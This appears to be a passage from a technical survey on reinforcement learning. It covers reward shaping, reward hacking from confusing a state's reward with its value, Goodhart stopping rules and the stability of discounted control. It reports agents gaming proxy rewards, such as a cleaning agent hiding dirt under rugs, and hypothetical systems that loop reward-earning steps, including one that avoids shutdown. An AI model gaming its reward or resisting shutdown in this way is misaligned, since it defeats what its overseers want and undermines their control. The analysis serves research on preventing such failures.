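The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the base reward, whatever that reward is. In the race with $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth 33.7 and finishing is worth 10. Shaping with any potential changes both values by the same amount, so circling stays 23.7 points ahead. In practice, good shaping may make matters worse by helping the agent find the unwanted policy sooner.

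In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a 5 by 5 grid, where it had to pick up four pieces of dirt and take each to a bin. The proxy reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the cells that didn't look dirty, so a cell with dirt hidden under a rug counted as clean. The true reward counted only deliveries to the bin. Because random exploration rarely found either way of earning reward, Osei added a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin. After 500 training runs, the agent had a proxy score of 23 out of 24 and a true score of 0. It had covered two pieces of dirt with rugs and delivered none.

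Osei then trained a second agent with the same kind of shaping, but added a penalty for covering dirt or keeping it until the end, and some demonstrations of honest cleaning. This agent also had a proxy score of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two pieces. The demonstrations probably helped it find the longer route to the bin. The penalty is not potential-based. A potential-based penalty could not have corrected the reward, because it would have left the best policy unchanged.

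## How a small error in the reward becomes a large loss

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving back. A designer can easily make the mistake of rewarding the agent for being in a better state, and then the agent can keep collecting reward by staying there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight error of this kind can make the worst possible policy look best. They compare policies by average reward per step, which is always finite here, so the whole loss comes from the wrong reward.

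### Paying for the means

People want some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. In an example from the paper, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Suppose she does so for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will keep serving her vegetables, even though she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

In an MDP, the true reward $R(s)$ expresses what a state is worth in itself. Its long-run value $V_*(s)$ is the bias of the best policy from there, that is, the total by which its rewards exceed the long-run average. A proxy $\tilde R$ confuses the two, or "conflates" them, if it is a mixture of both:

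$$c\,\tilde R(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,R(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

The number $\beta$, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how average reward ranks policies.

### Three states

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a reward of $M$. Despite its name, the terminal goal doesn't end the run. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental state with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state.

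Only three policies matter. The agent can idle in the common state, which averages 0. It can stay in the instrumental state forever, which averages −1, the lowest average possible. Or it can keep moving, which the designer wants. A round then takes $1/\varepsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$, so cycling averages

$$\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2} = \frac{\varepsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

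With $M = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1/25$ and the value of the common state set to 0, the instrumental state has a value of 17.6 and the goal has a value of 19.3. The instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is nearly as high as the goal's because the agent is one step from the goal and has already finished the long wait. With $\beta = 0.1$, the proxy reward is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 17.6 = 0.86$ per step in the instrumental state and 19.93 at the goal.

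The table gives the averages for $M = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Idling averages 0 under both rewards.

| ε | Cycling, true average | Cycling, proxy average | Staying, proxy average | True average of the best proxy policy | β at which staying takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 0.46 | 2.71 | 0.288 |
| 1/15 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.126 |
| 1/25 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 | −1 | 0.095 |
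| 1/50 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −1 | 0.072 |
| 1/100 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 | 0.061 |

The best proxy policy switches from cycling to staying when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.044. Just above that threshold, the agent does exactly what the designer wants, so she gets no warning that just below it the agent will do worse than if it had never moved.

For any $M$ above 1, staying is the best proxy policy when

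$$\beta > \frac{(1+2\varepsilon)\,\bigl(1+(M+1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)}{M+(M+2)\,\varepsilon+(M+1)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

which is roughly $1/M + \varepsilon$ when both terms are small. With $M = 20$, the proxy therefore needs at least 5% conflation to cause the failure, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 0.2% is enough.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_0$, however small, if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. Their proof uses $\varepsilon < \beta_0/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_0^2$. For 10% conflation, that means $\varepsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900, but the table shows that the failure starts at much less extreme values.

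Discounting makes the returns finite but doesn't remove the problem. With $\varepsilon = 1/25$, the same proxy and $\gamma = 0.999$, an agent in the instrumental state gets a discounted proxy return of 859 for staying and 788 for cycling, even though the true return of staying is −1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the proxy return is 86 for staying and 95 for cycling, so a shorter horizon can hide the designer's mistake, as in the race.

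### Why the margin is so thin

A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state. Since the three shares add up to 1, we can draw them as a point in a triangle, with the common state at the bottom left, the instrumental state at the bottom right and the goal at the top. At $\varepsilon = 1/25$ no policy spends more than 1/27 of its time at the goal, so the agent can reach only a sliver along the bottom. This sliver is also a triangle, with idling at its left corner, staying at its right corner and cycling at the third, just above the left one.

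Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. The true reward points 2.4 degrees to the left of vertical. The long upper edge of the sliver runs from cycling to staying, and the direction perpendicular to it is 1.9 degrees to the right of vertical. A reward that points further right than this makes staying the best policy. The value function points 55 degrees to the right, so mixing in a tenth of it turns the proxy to 2.2 degrees to the right, which makes staying the best policy under the proxy.

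A smaller $\varepsilon$ flattens the sliver and moves the limit closer to vertical, and a larger $M$ moves the true reward closer to vertical. As both approach vertical, the angle between them shrinks, so a smaller turn towards the value function is enough to cross it.

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions behind the failure. First, the agent can't often visit states with a high true reward. Second, some state has a high value but a true reward well below average, and the agent can visit it as often as it likes. In the example, the failure requires both conditions. If the goal led straight back to the instrumental state, the agent could alternate between the two. The proxy reward is always higher at the goal than in the instrumental state, so alternating would give the agent more proxy reward than staying, at any degree of conflation. If the agent couldn't stay in the instrumental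 state, a reward there would only encourage it to pass through on the way to the goal.

### How learning from choices produces the error

A designer may confuse reward and value when writing a reward by hand, as with bonuses for progress. But the same error can arise when nobody writes the reward at all. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people see two short runs and choose the one they prefer, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. It assumes that a person chooses run $h$ over run $h'$ with probability

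$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{t} \tilde R(s_t) - \sum_{t} \tilde R(s'_t)\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*SP3O* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes people choose between runs based only on each run's undiscounted sum of rewards. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple reason to doubt this. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure, and only the treasure gives a reward. Every run that stops short of the treasure has a sum of zero, so under this assumption people would choose between those runs at random. They would presumably pick the run that gets closer instead.

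Suppose a person scores a run by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, the reward $\tilde R$ that the standard method learns equals $V_*$ up to a constant. For a step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ or to $s_1'$, the reward of $s_0$ cancels, so the person picks $s_1$ with probability $\sigma(V_*(s_1) - V_*(s_1'))$. The standard method models this probability as $\sigma(\tilde R(s_1) - \tilde R(s_1'))$. Since $\sigma$ is one-to-one, the best fit makes the two differences equal.

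In the three-state example at $\varepsilon = 1/25$, the person almost always prefers a step into the instrumental state to another step in the common state. The algorithm infers that the instrumental state's reward is 17.6 higher than the common state's, when it is actually 1 lower. Staying in the instrumental state then has an average proxy reward of 17.6, compared with about 1.4 for cycling. With full conflation, the goal doesn't have to be valuable for this to happen, because staying beats cycling whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 1.04 here.

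Comparing longer runs should reduce the error, because the value of the last state is then only one of many terms. Marklund and colleagues still expect some mixture of reward and value, which could be enough to cause the failure.

### Learning the future value separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose putting the missing term into the model. The score of a run becomes

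$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

and the algorithm learns both $R$ and $V$ from the choices. It then trains the agent on $R$ alone. The data can separate the two because $V$ counts only where a run ends and $R$ counts at every step before that. If both runs end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on $R$.

The learned $R$ provably ranks endless runs as the person does under two assumptions. First, some reward function must express her preferences over endless runs. Second, when she compares two short runs, she must prefer the one whose continuation she would prefer, given some fixed belief about what happens afterward. This belief may be wrong, as long as it implies that the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

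To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so puts a high value on the other corners. The two make different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. With runs of three states, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated person assigned larger values to states, and faster when the choices were only between runs with the same end state.

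The method also works if people ignore the future, since the algorithm can then learn that $V$ is zero. It can fail if people judge each action by how much worse it is than the best available one and are mistaken about how the environment works. The experiment couldn't reveal such problems, because the simulated people followed the assumed model exactly.

An error of 0.1 may also be too large. In the three-state example at $\varepsilon = 1/25$, the true rewards range from −1 to 20. Raising the instrumental state's reward by about 1.8, or 8% of that range, is enough to make staying the best policy. More choices would shrink the error, but how small it has to be depends on the environment.

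### When no reversal is possible

A designer might hope for a proxy that is inaccurate but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The cleaning robot's proxy of 1 point per room and the true room values of 1, 1.5 and 2 are unhackable in this sense.

That proxy is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

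Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when all policies are allowed, including random ones. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Policies are again points in space, and rewards are directions. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step from a given policy raises one return and lowers the other. The only requirement is that the policy can vary a little in every direction. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these sets still leave that room.

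The result changes if only finitely many policies are allowed, for example those that fix one action per state. If we gradually turn the true reward until two policies are about to switch order, they tie, and the turned reward is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, a reward can only agree with the true reward's order, reverse it or make the policies tie. The same paper shows that an agent's mistaken model of its environment can also reverse the order of policies, and that restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee a harmless approximation in that case.

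Hackable rewards need not lead to a bad result. At $\varepsilon = 1/15$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the three-state proxy wrongly ranks staying above idling, but cycling is still best under both rewards. This misranking appears at about 5.6% conflation, and the proxy's best policy changes at 12.6%. In between, an agent that finds the best policy is safe, but one that stops learning too soon may settle in the instrumental state.

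Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, most of which an agent is unlikely to come across. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind. They chose this condition because designers pick proxies that track what they want under such behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy did.

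The three-state example fits this definition well. Suppose the base policy chooses at random between moving and staying, with $\varepsilon = 1/25$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Over a long run, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.99, and the base policy earns an average true reward of 0.34. Optimising the proxy lowers that average to −1. A designer who checked the proxy against data from the random policy would find it nearly perfect, because the agent seldom spends long in the instrumental state under that policy.

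### Stopping before the turn

If optimizing the proxy is useful at first and harmful later, one could stop training in between. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues measure the error in a proxy by the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, after removing any differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. An angle of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

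Their explanation is again geometric. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between this direction and the one that raises the true return fastest is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too, until the policy reaches the edge of what is possible. The policy then has to move along the edge, which may lower the true return. With each further turn, the proxy return rises more slowly for the same amount of change in behaviour.

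The stopping rule uses this slowdown. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops at policy $\pi_i$ when the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F_{\pi_{i+1}} - F_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde R\rVert$$

where $\lVert \tilde R\rVert$ is the size of the proxy after the same differences are removed. Below this rate of gain, some true reward within the angle $\theta$ would get worse.

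The rule works very well in the three-state example at $\varepsilon = 1/25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with shares of time instead of discounted visits. From random behaviour, the steepest path leads first to cycling and then along the upper edge to staying. The move from cycling to staying changes where the agent spends nearly all its time but raises the proxy average only from 0.77 to 0.86. The true angle is 4.6 degrees, but any limit between about 0.3 and 32 degrees would stop training exactly at cycling.

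In general, the stopping rule gives up more reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on grid worlds, randomly generated MDPs and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. It prevented every drop in true return, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to stop training as soon as going further would lower the return under any possible true reward, even if it would raise the return under most of them. It also relies on a correct limit for the angle $\theta$. If the designer sets this limit too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

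Two other approaches keep training but change the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the policy for visiting different states than the base policy does, and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of plausible proxies at once.

### Are the examples built to fail?

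The rewards and probabilities in the three-state example were chosen to make a small error as costly as possible, and the paper says that its theorem covers only this example. It also says that its definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward will hardly ever be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem therefore proves that a small error can be disastrous, but doesn't show how often this happens.

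The experiments of Karwowski and colleagues come closer to an answer, since nobody designed their environments to fail. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, which is common enough to worry about, though most wrong proxies didn't produce such a drop. But the figure comes from small problems with random rewards, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Laidlaw and colleagues studied more realistic cases, including traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language models trained on human feedback. In all of them the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, yet optimising the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. Several of these cases were already known tests for reward hacking, so they don't show how common it is either, and they don't test specifically for confusion of reward and value.

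For that error, checking a task against the two conditions is more useful. The race meets both, because the agent can finish only once but can pass the checkpoint forever. So does the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. A chess program that earned points on every move for holding a winning position could earn more by delaying checkmate, though the rules limit how long it could wait. The travelling salesman problem fails the second condition because the agent can't linger anywhere.

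Marklund and colleagues describe two more hypothetical cases. One concerns obsessive compulsive disorder, which therapists treat by asking patients to resist a compulsion, first for about a minute and then for longer. An AI therapist whose reward was based on experts' choices between transcripts might receive reward for each short success. The reward stops when a cured patient leaves, so the policy that maximizes this proxy reward may be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider would surely notice and correct this fault, but the reward might contain others like it.

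The other case is a system that its owner wants to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the system can collect more reward by repeating those steps than by shutting down. The usual argument is that an AI system might resist shutdown because staying on helps it reach some other goal. Here the owner's goal is the shutdown itself, and the system stays on because the proxy rewards approaching it. This would require steps that the system can keep repeating, such as saving its work or closing and reopening a program. If it could take each step only once, the reward would run out and it would gain nothing by waiting.

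## Control theory: finite cost with an unstable system

Control engineers usually minimize total cost instead of maximizing total reward. They also want stability, which means that the system returns to its target after a disturbance. A finite undiscounted cost often proves that a system is stable, but the policy that minimizes discounted cost may let the system drift ever further from its target, even if the cost function is exactly right.

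### The linear quadratic regulator

In the simplest model the state $x$ is a single number, the distance from the target. The controller applies a push $u$ at each step, and the next state is $ax + u$. If $a$ is above 1, any deviation grows when the controller does nothing. Each step costs

$$q x^2 + r u^2$$

where $q$ is the price of being off target and $r$ is the price of effort. Engineers call the task of minimising the total a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, because the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic.

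Doubling the starting state and every push quadruples the cost, so the lowest discounted cost from $x$ has the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Bellman's equation becomes

$$P x^2 = \min_u \left[\, q x^2 + r u^2 + \gamma P\,(ax+u)^2 \,\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + \gamma P(ax+u) = 0$. The best push and the resulting next state are therefore

$$u = -\frac{\gamma P a}{r+\gamma P}\,x, \qquad ax+u = \frac{ar}{r+\gamma P}\,x$$

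Putting this push back into Bellman's equation gives the discounted Riccati equation, which determines $P$:

$$P = q + \frac{\gamma a^2 r P}{r+\gamma P}$$

The optimal controller multiplies the state by the same factor, $ar/(r+\gamma P)$, at every step. For positive $a$, the system is stable if this factor is below 1.

### Growth at a finite cost

Now let $a = 2$ and $q = r = 1$, so that the state doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use this example, which they take from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The Riccati equation becomes

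$$\gamma P^2 + (1-5\gamma)P - 1 = 0$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the positive solution is $P = 2+\sqrt5$, or about 4.24. The factor is $2/(1+4.24) = 0.38$, so the state shrinks quickly. With $\gamma = 0.25$, $P$ is about 2.56 and the factor is $2/(1+0.64) = 1.22$. Under the optimal controller, the state then grows by 22% a step, so after 50 steps it is about 20,000 times its starting size.

The discounted cost is still only 2.56 times the square of the starting state, because the cost grows by about 49% at each step but its weight falls by three quarters. The costs have no upper limit, so the general bound on discounted returns doesn't apply. Without the discount, the same controller has an infinite cost.

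The table gives costs as multiples of the squared starting state.

| γ | State multiplied each step by | Discounted cost | Undiscounted cost of the same controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.53 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 2.56 | infinite |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3.00 | infinite |
| 0.35 | 0.96 | 3.07 | 29.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 3.56 | 5.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 4.16 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The controller loses stability at $\gamma = 1/3$. The factor equals 1 when $\gamma P = 1$, and the Riccati equation then gives $P = 1 + 4/2 = 3$.

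An engineer who looked only at the discounted cost would notice nothing wrong at this point, and would even see the cost fall as the controller got worse. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (2025) proves for a broader class of systems that heavier discounting never raises the lowest achievable cost. A low discounted cost is therefore not evidence of good control. The undiscounted cost, however, rises steeply as $\gamma$ approaches 1/3 from above. If $q$ is positive, the sum of $qx^2$ over infinitely many steps can be finite only if $x$ goes to zero. An infinite undiscounted cost is therefore a useful warning in control, and discounting can make the cost finite without stabilizing the system.

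The cost function is not at fault here, just as it wasn't in the corridor of Georgiev and colleagues. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the stable controller from the last row has a discounted cost of about 3.75, compared with 2.56 for the unstable one, so minimizing discounted cost selects the unstable controller. That would be sensible for a machine with a 75% chance of being scrapped at each step, but not for one that has to run for years.

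A discount factor of 0.25 is unusually low, but the threshold depends on the system. For any $a$ above 1, the same calculation gives

$$\gamma^* = \frac{r(a-1)}{q + r\,a(a-1)}$$

If the state grows by only 1% a step and $r$ is 10,000 times $q$, the threshold is about 0.98. An ordinary discount factor can therefore hide a slow instability when control is heavily penalized.

### Discounting as damping

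Rescaling the state and the push shows where the instability comes from. Let $z_t = \gamma^{t/2}x_t$ and $v_t = \gamma^{t/2}u_t$. The discounted cost of the original system then equals the undiscounted cost of a system with

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\gamma}\,(a z_t + v_t)$$

Discounting is thus equivalent to solving the undiscounted problem for a system with more damping. With $a = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the damped state stays constant without control, while the real state doubles at each step. The optimal controller multiplies the damped state by 0.61 at each step and the real state by 1.22.

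An engineer could try to restore stability by increasing $q$, the penalty weight on the state. In the example at $\gamma = 0.25$, any $q$ above 2 is enough, but this threshold depends on how strongly the push acts. If a push of $u$ moved the state by only $0.1u$, $q$ would have to exceed 200.

Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that no fixed choice of cost weights guarantees a stable discounted optimum. They take a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at each step if left alone. For any positive weights and any $\gamma$ below 1/4, they can choose how the inputs act on the two variables so that a stabilising controller exists but the discounted optimum is unstable. They call this the "impossibility of reward shaping", though it concerns the cost weights, not potential-based shaping.

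Their remedy, discount annealing, raises $\gamma$ gradually. In the one-variable example, suppose $\gamma$ starts at 0.2, where even doing nothing has a finite cost. The best controller for that $\gamma$ multiplies the state by 1.38 at each step, and its cost stays finite for any $\gamma$ below about 0.52. The algorithm can then raise $\gamma$ to, say, 0.45 and improve the controller again. The new controller multiplies the state by 0.79, which makes the system stable, so $\gamma$ can go to 1.

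Policy gradient methods for undiscounted LQR previously needed a stabilising controller to start from. Discount annealing finds one using only a simulator, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the number of steps by a polynomial. For smooth nonlinear systems, they guarantee stability only near the target. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) extends the method to find a single controller that stabilises many systems.

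### What the undiscounted cost can miss

Even without discounting, the total cost reliably indicates stability only if the system is stabilisable and detectable. Bertsekas (2017) states both conditions for linear systems in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*. A system is stabilisable if some linear controller brings the state to zero from any starting point. It is detectable if the state must go to zero whenever the control inputs and the part of the state that enters the cost go to zero.

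Suppose a system has two parts, $y$ and $z$, and the control input $u$ affects only $y$. Without control, both parts double at each step, so the system isn't stabilisable. Each step costs $y^2 + z^2 + u^2$. Unless $z$ starts at zero, every policy has infinite total cost. A controller that brings $y$ to zero therefore scores the same as one that lets $y$ grow without bound, even though the cost function is sensible.

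Comparing running totals, as Bowling and colleagues do, solves the ranking problem because $z$ adds the same amount under every policy. Discounting is a poor substitute. Since $z^2$ quadruples at each step, the discounted total is finite only for $\gamma$ below 1/4, and at any such $\gamma$ the best controller lets $y$ grow too.

A system that isn't detectable has the opposite problem. In Bertsekas's example the cost is $u^2$ alone, so $q = 0$. Applying no control is optimal because it gives zero cost, but for $a = 2$ the state then doubles at every step. The return is finite, but the reward is misspecified because the designer wanted the state near its target and the cost doesn't penalize distance from it.

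Among linear controllers that stabilise this system, the best one halves the state at each step and has cost $3x^2$. The Riccati equation, $P = 4P/(1+P)$, has solutions 0 and 3. Value iteration stays at 0 if it starts there, but converges to 3 from any positive value. From 0.01, it reaches 2.95 in seven rounds. An algorithm can therefore find the controller the designer wanted because it fails to minimise the cost she wrote.

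A more dependable remedy is to add a small penalty for being away from the target. Bertsekas shrinks this penalty towards zero and obtains the lowest cost among stable policies. With $q = 0.001$, for example, the optimal controller already halves the state almost exactly at each step. In an undiscounted sum, a tiny term can decide the outcome, as the lap bonus did in the race, but here that helps the designer. Discounting weakens the effect. With a tiny $q$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the state still grows by about 25% a step, and stability requires $\gamma$ above roughly 1/2.

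Bellman's equation can have several solutions even when both conditions hold. In the original example with $q = 1$ and no discount, $P$ can be 4.24 or −0.24, and the controller based on the negative value multiplies the state by 2.62 at each step. The negative value can't be the true total cost, since no cost is negative, but an algorithm that only tries to satisfy the equation may still converge to it. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that with $n$ state variables there are typically at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, only one of which gives a stable system. For five variables, that is at least 252 solutions. The paper also reports that learning algorithms do converge to unstable solutions, and presents a neural network that rules them out by allowing only positive value estimates away from the target. With a discount, at most one solution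 is stable, and in the example neither is stable at $\gamma = 0.25$.

### Testing a discounted controller

With a full model, an engineer can check a linear controller directly by computing how fast the controlled system grows or shrinks. A learning algorithm may have only an estimate of the value function, so researchers have looked for tests that rely mainly on $P$. If $c$ is the cost of the present step and $x'$ is the next state, Bellman's equation gives

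$$\gamma\,(Px^2 - Px'^2) = c - (1-\gamma)Px^2$$

The cost still to come therefore falls whenever the present step costs more than $(1-\gamma)Px^2$. If it falls at every step, the system is stable, because the cost still to come is then a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and keeps decreasing.

*Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier tests of this kind reject many stable controllers. One test ignores the cost of the push and requires $q > (1-\gamma)P$. In the one-variable example, it certifies only discount factors above 0.75, although the true threshold is 1/3. Including the cost of the push makes the test exact for one variable but not for several. A stable system with several variables can pass through states with a higher value on its way to the target, and the test wrongly counts this as a failure.

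Their example has two state variables, and both die out slowly if the controller does nothing. The optimal discounted controller nevertheless makes the system unstable when $\gamma$ is between 0.02 and 0.12. (This can't happen with one variable, because the factor never exceeds $a$.) Below 0.02 the controller hardly acts, and the system is stable again. The older test, which counts the cost of the push, guarantees stability only for discount factors of 0.97 and above.

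De Brusse and colleagues replace the older tests with a weaker condition. For one variable it is

$$q + \frac{\gamma^2P^2}{r} > (1-\gamma)P$$

The added term is never negative, so every controller that passes the test without the push cost also satisfies the condition. They prove that the condition is sufficient by assuming that some part of the controlled system doesn't shrink and deriving a contradiction, so the value function no longer has to fall at each step. The condition gives exactly 1/3 in the one-variable example and certifies $\gamma$ from 0.30 upwards in the other. They also give an exact test, which adds to the value function a correction that may be negative in some directions. This test requires the full model, so it has limited practical advantage over computing the growth rates.

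Long and colleagues relax the older requirement by letting their function rise for a while, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next several steps is below its current value. For the one-variable example, an earlier test by Postoyan and colleagues certifies discount factors above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3.

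### Stability at a small extra cost

Sometimes the discount factor has to stay low, for example because the algorithm has little data. De Brusse and colleagues therefore look for a stable controller whose cost is only slightly higher than that of the unstable optimum.

The one-variable example shows that this can be cheap. At $\gamma = 0.25$, a controller that multiplies the state by $f$ has a discounted cost of

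$$\frac{1+(2-f)^2}{1-0.25f^2}$$

times the squared starting state. With $f = 0.9$ this is 2.77, only 8% above the optimum of 2.56. But there is no best stable controller, because the cost keeps falling as $f$ approaches 1. At $f = 0.99$ the discounted cost is 2.68, while the undiscounted cost is over 100. An engineer who wants a comfortable margin of stability has to ask for it separately.

De Brusse and colleagues give two design methods that an ordinary convex optimiser can carry out. The first minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the cost from a given starting state, subject to stability. The second searches for a stable controller as close as possible to the optimal one. In their two-variable example, the first method's controller has a cost up to 30% above the optimum, while the second's is less than 0.1% above it. Results were similar for sixteen other starting states, but all were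 for the same system.

They also modify policy iteration, which alternates between computing a controller's cost and improving the controller. The standard improvement may jump to an unstable controller. Their version starts from a stable one and takes only a partial step towards the standard improvement, small enough to preserve stability. They prove that the cost never rises from one round to the next.

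### Nonlinear systems and noise

For nonlinear systems there is usually no simple formula for the threshold. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives sufficient conditions for a discounted optimum to stabilise such a system. Postoyan and colleagues showed, under conditions similar to stabilisability and detectability, that for any bounded set of starting states and any distance from the target, the discounted optimal controller brings the state within that distance if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other time-dependent costs. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) gives stability guarantees for policy iteration even when the initial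 policy isn't stabilising.

Long and colleagues apply their multi-step test to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A second neural network adds a correction to the learned value function, and training adjusts the correction until the weighted average falls. The test succeeded at all 10,000 sampled states for a pendulum that must swing itself upright, and at all one million for a pole on a cart. Sampling can miss a state where the test fails, so these results are strong evidence but not proof. In three further experiments, Long and colleagues trained the controller and the test function together and used a program to prove stability within a region. Looking three steps ahead instead of one roughly doubled the region proven stable for the pendulum, but enlarged it by only 10% for a simulated quadrotor.

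The state cost and the control cost can also have different discount rates. Casas and Kunisch (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors*, study systems spread out in space, such as a heated body with a chemical reaction inside. They prove that an optimal control exists if the discount on the state cost is strong enough to outweigh the fastest possible growth of the state. But discounting the control cost as well can produce states that grow without limit, because a control that never fades then has a finite cost. Some of their results therefore require a weaker discount on the control than on the state.

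Random disturbances cause a different problem. If fresh noise enters at every step, the state never settles, and as Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, point out, the undiscounted cost is then often infinite for every policy. In the one-variable example with noise of variance 1, the lowest discounted cost becomes

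$$Px^2 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,P$$

Starting on target, the discounted cost is about 37 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 419 at $\gamma = 0.99$. As with the server, even a good controller now has an infinite total cost, but the average cost per step still separates stable controllers from unstable ones. This average is 5.47 for the controller at $\gamma = 0.5$, equal to its undiscounted cost without noise, and infinite for the controller at $\gamma = 0.25$.

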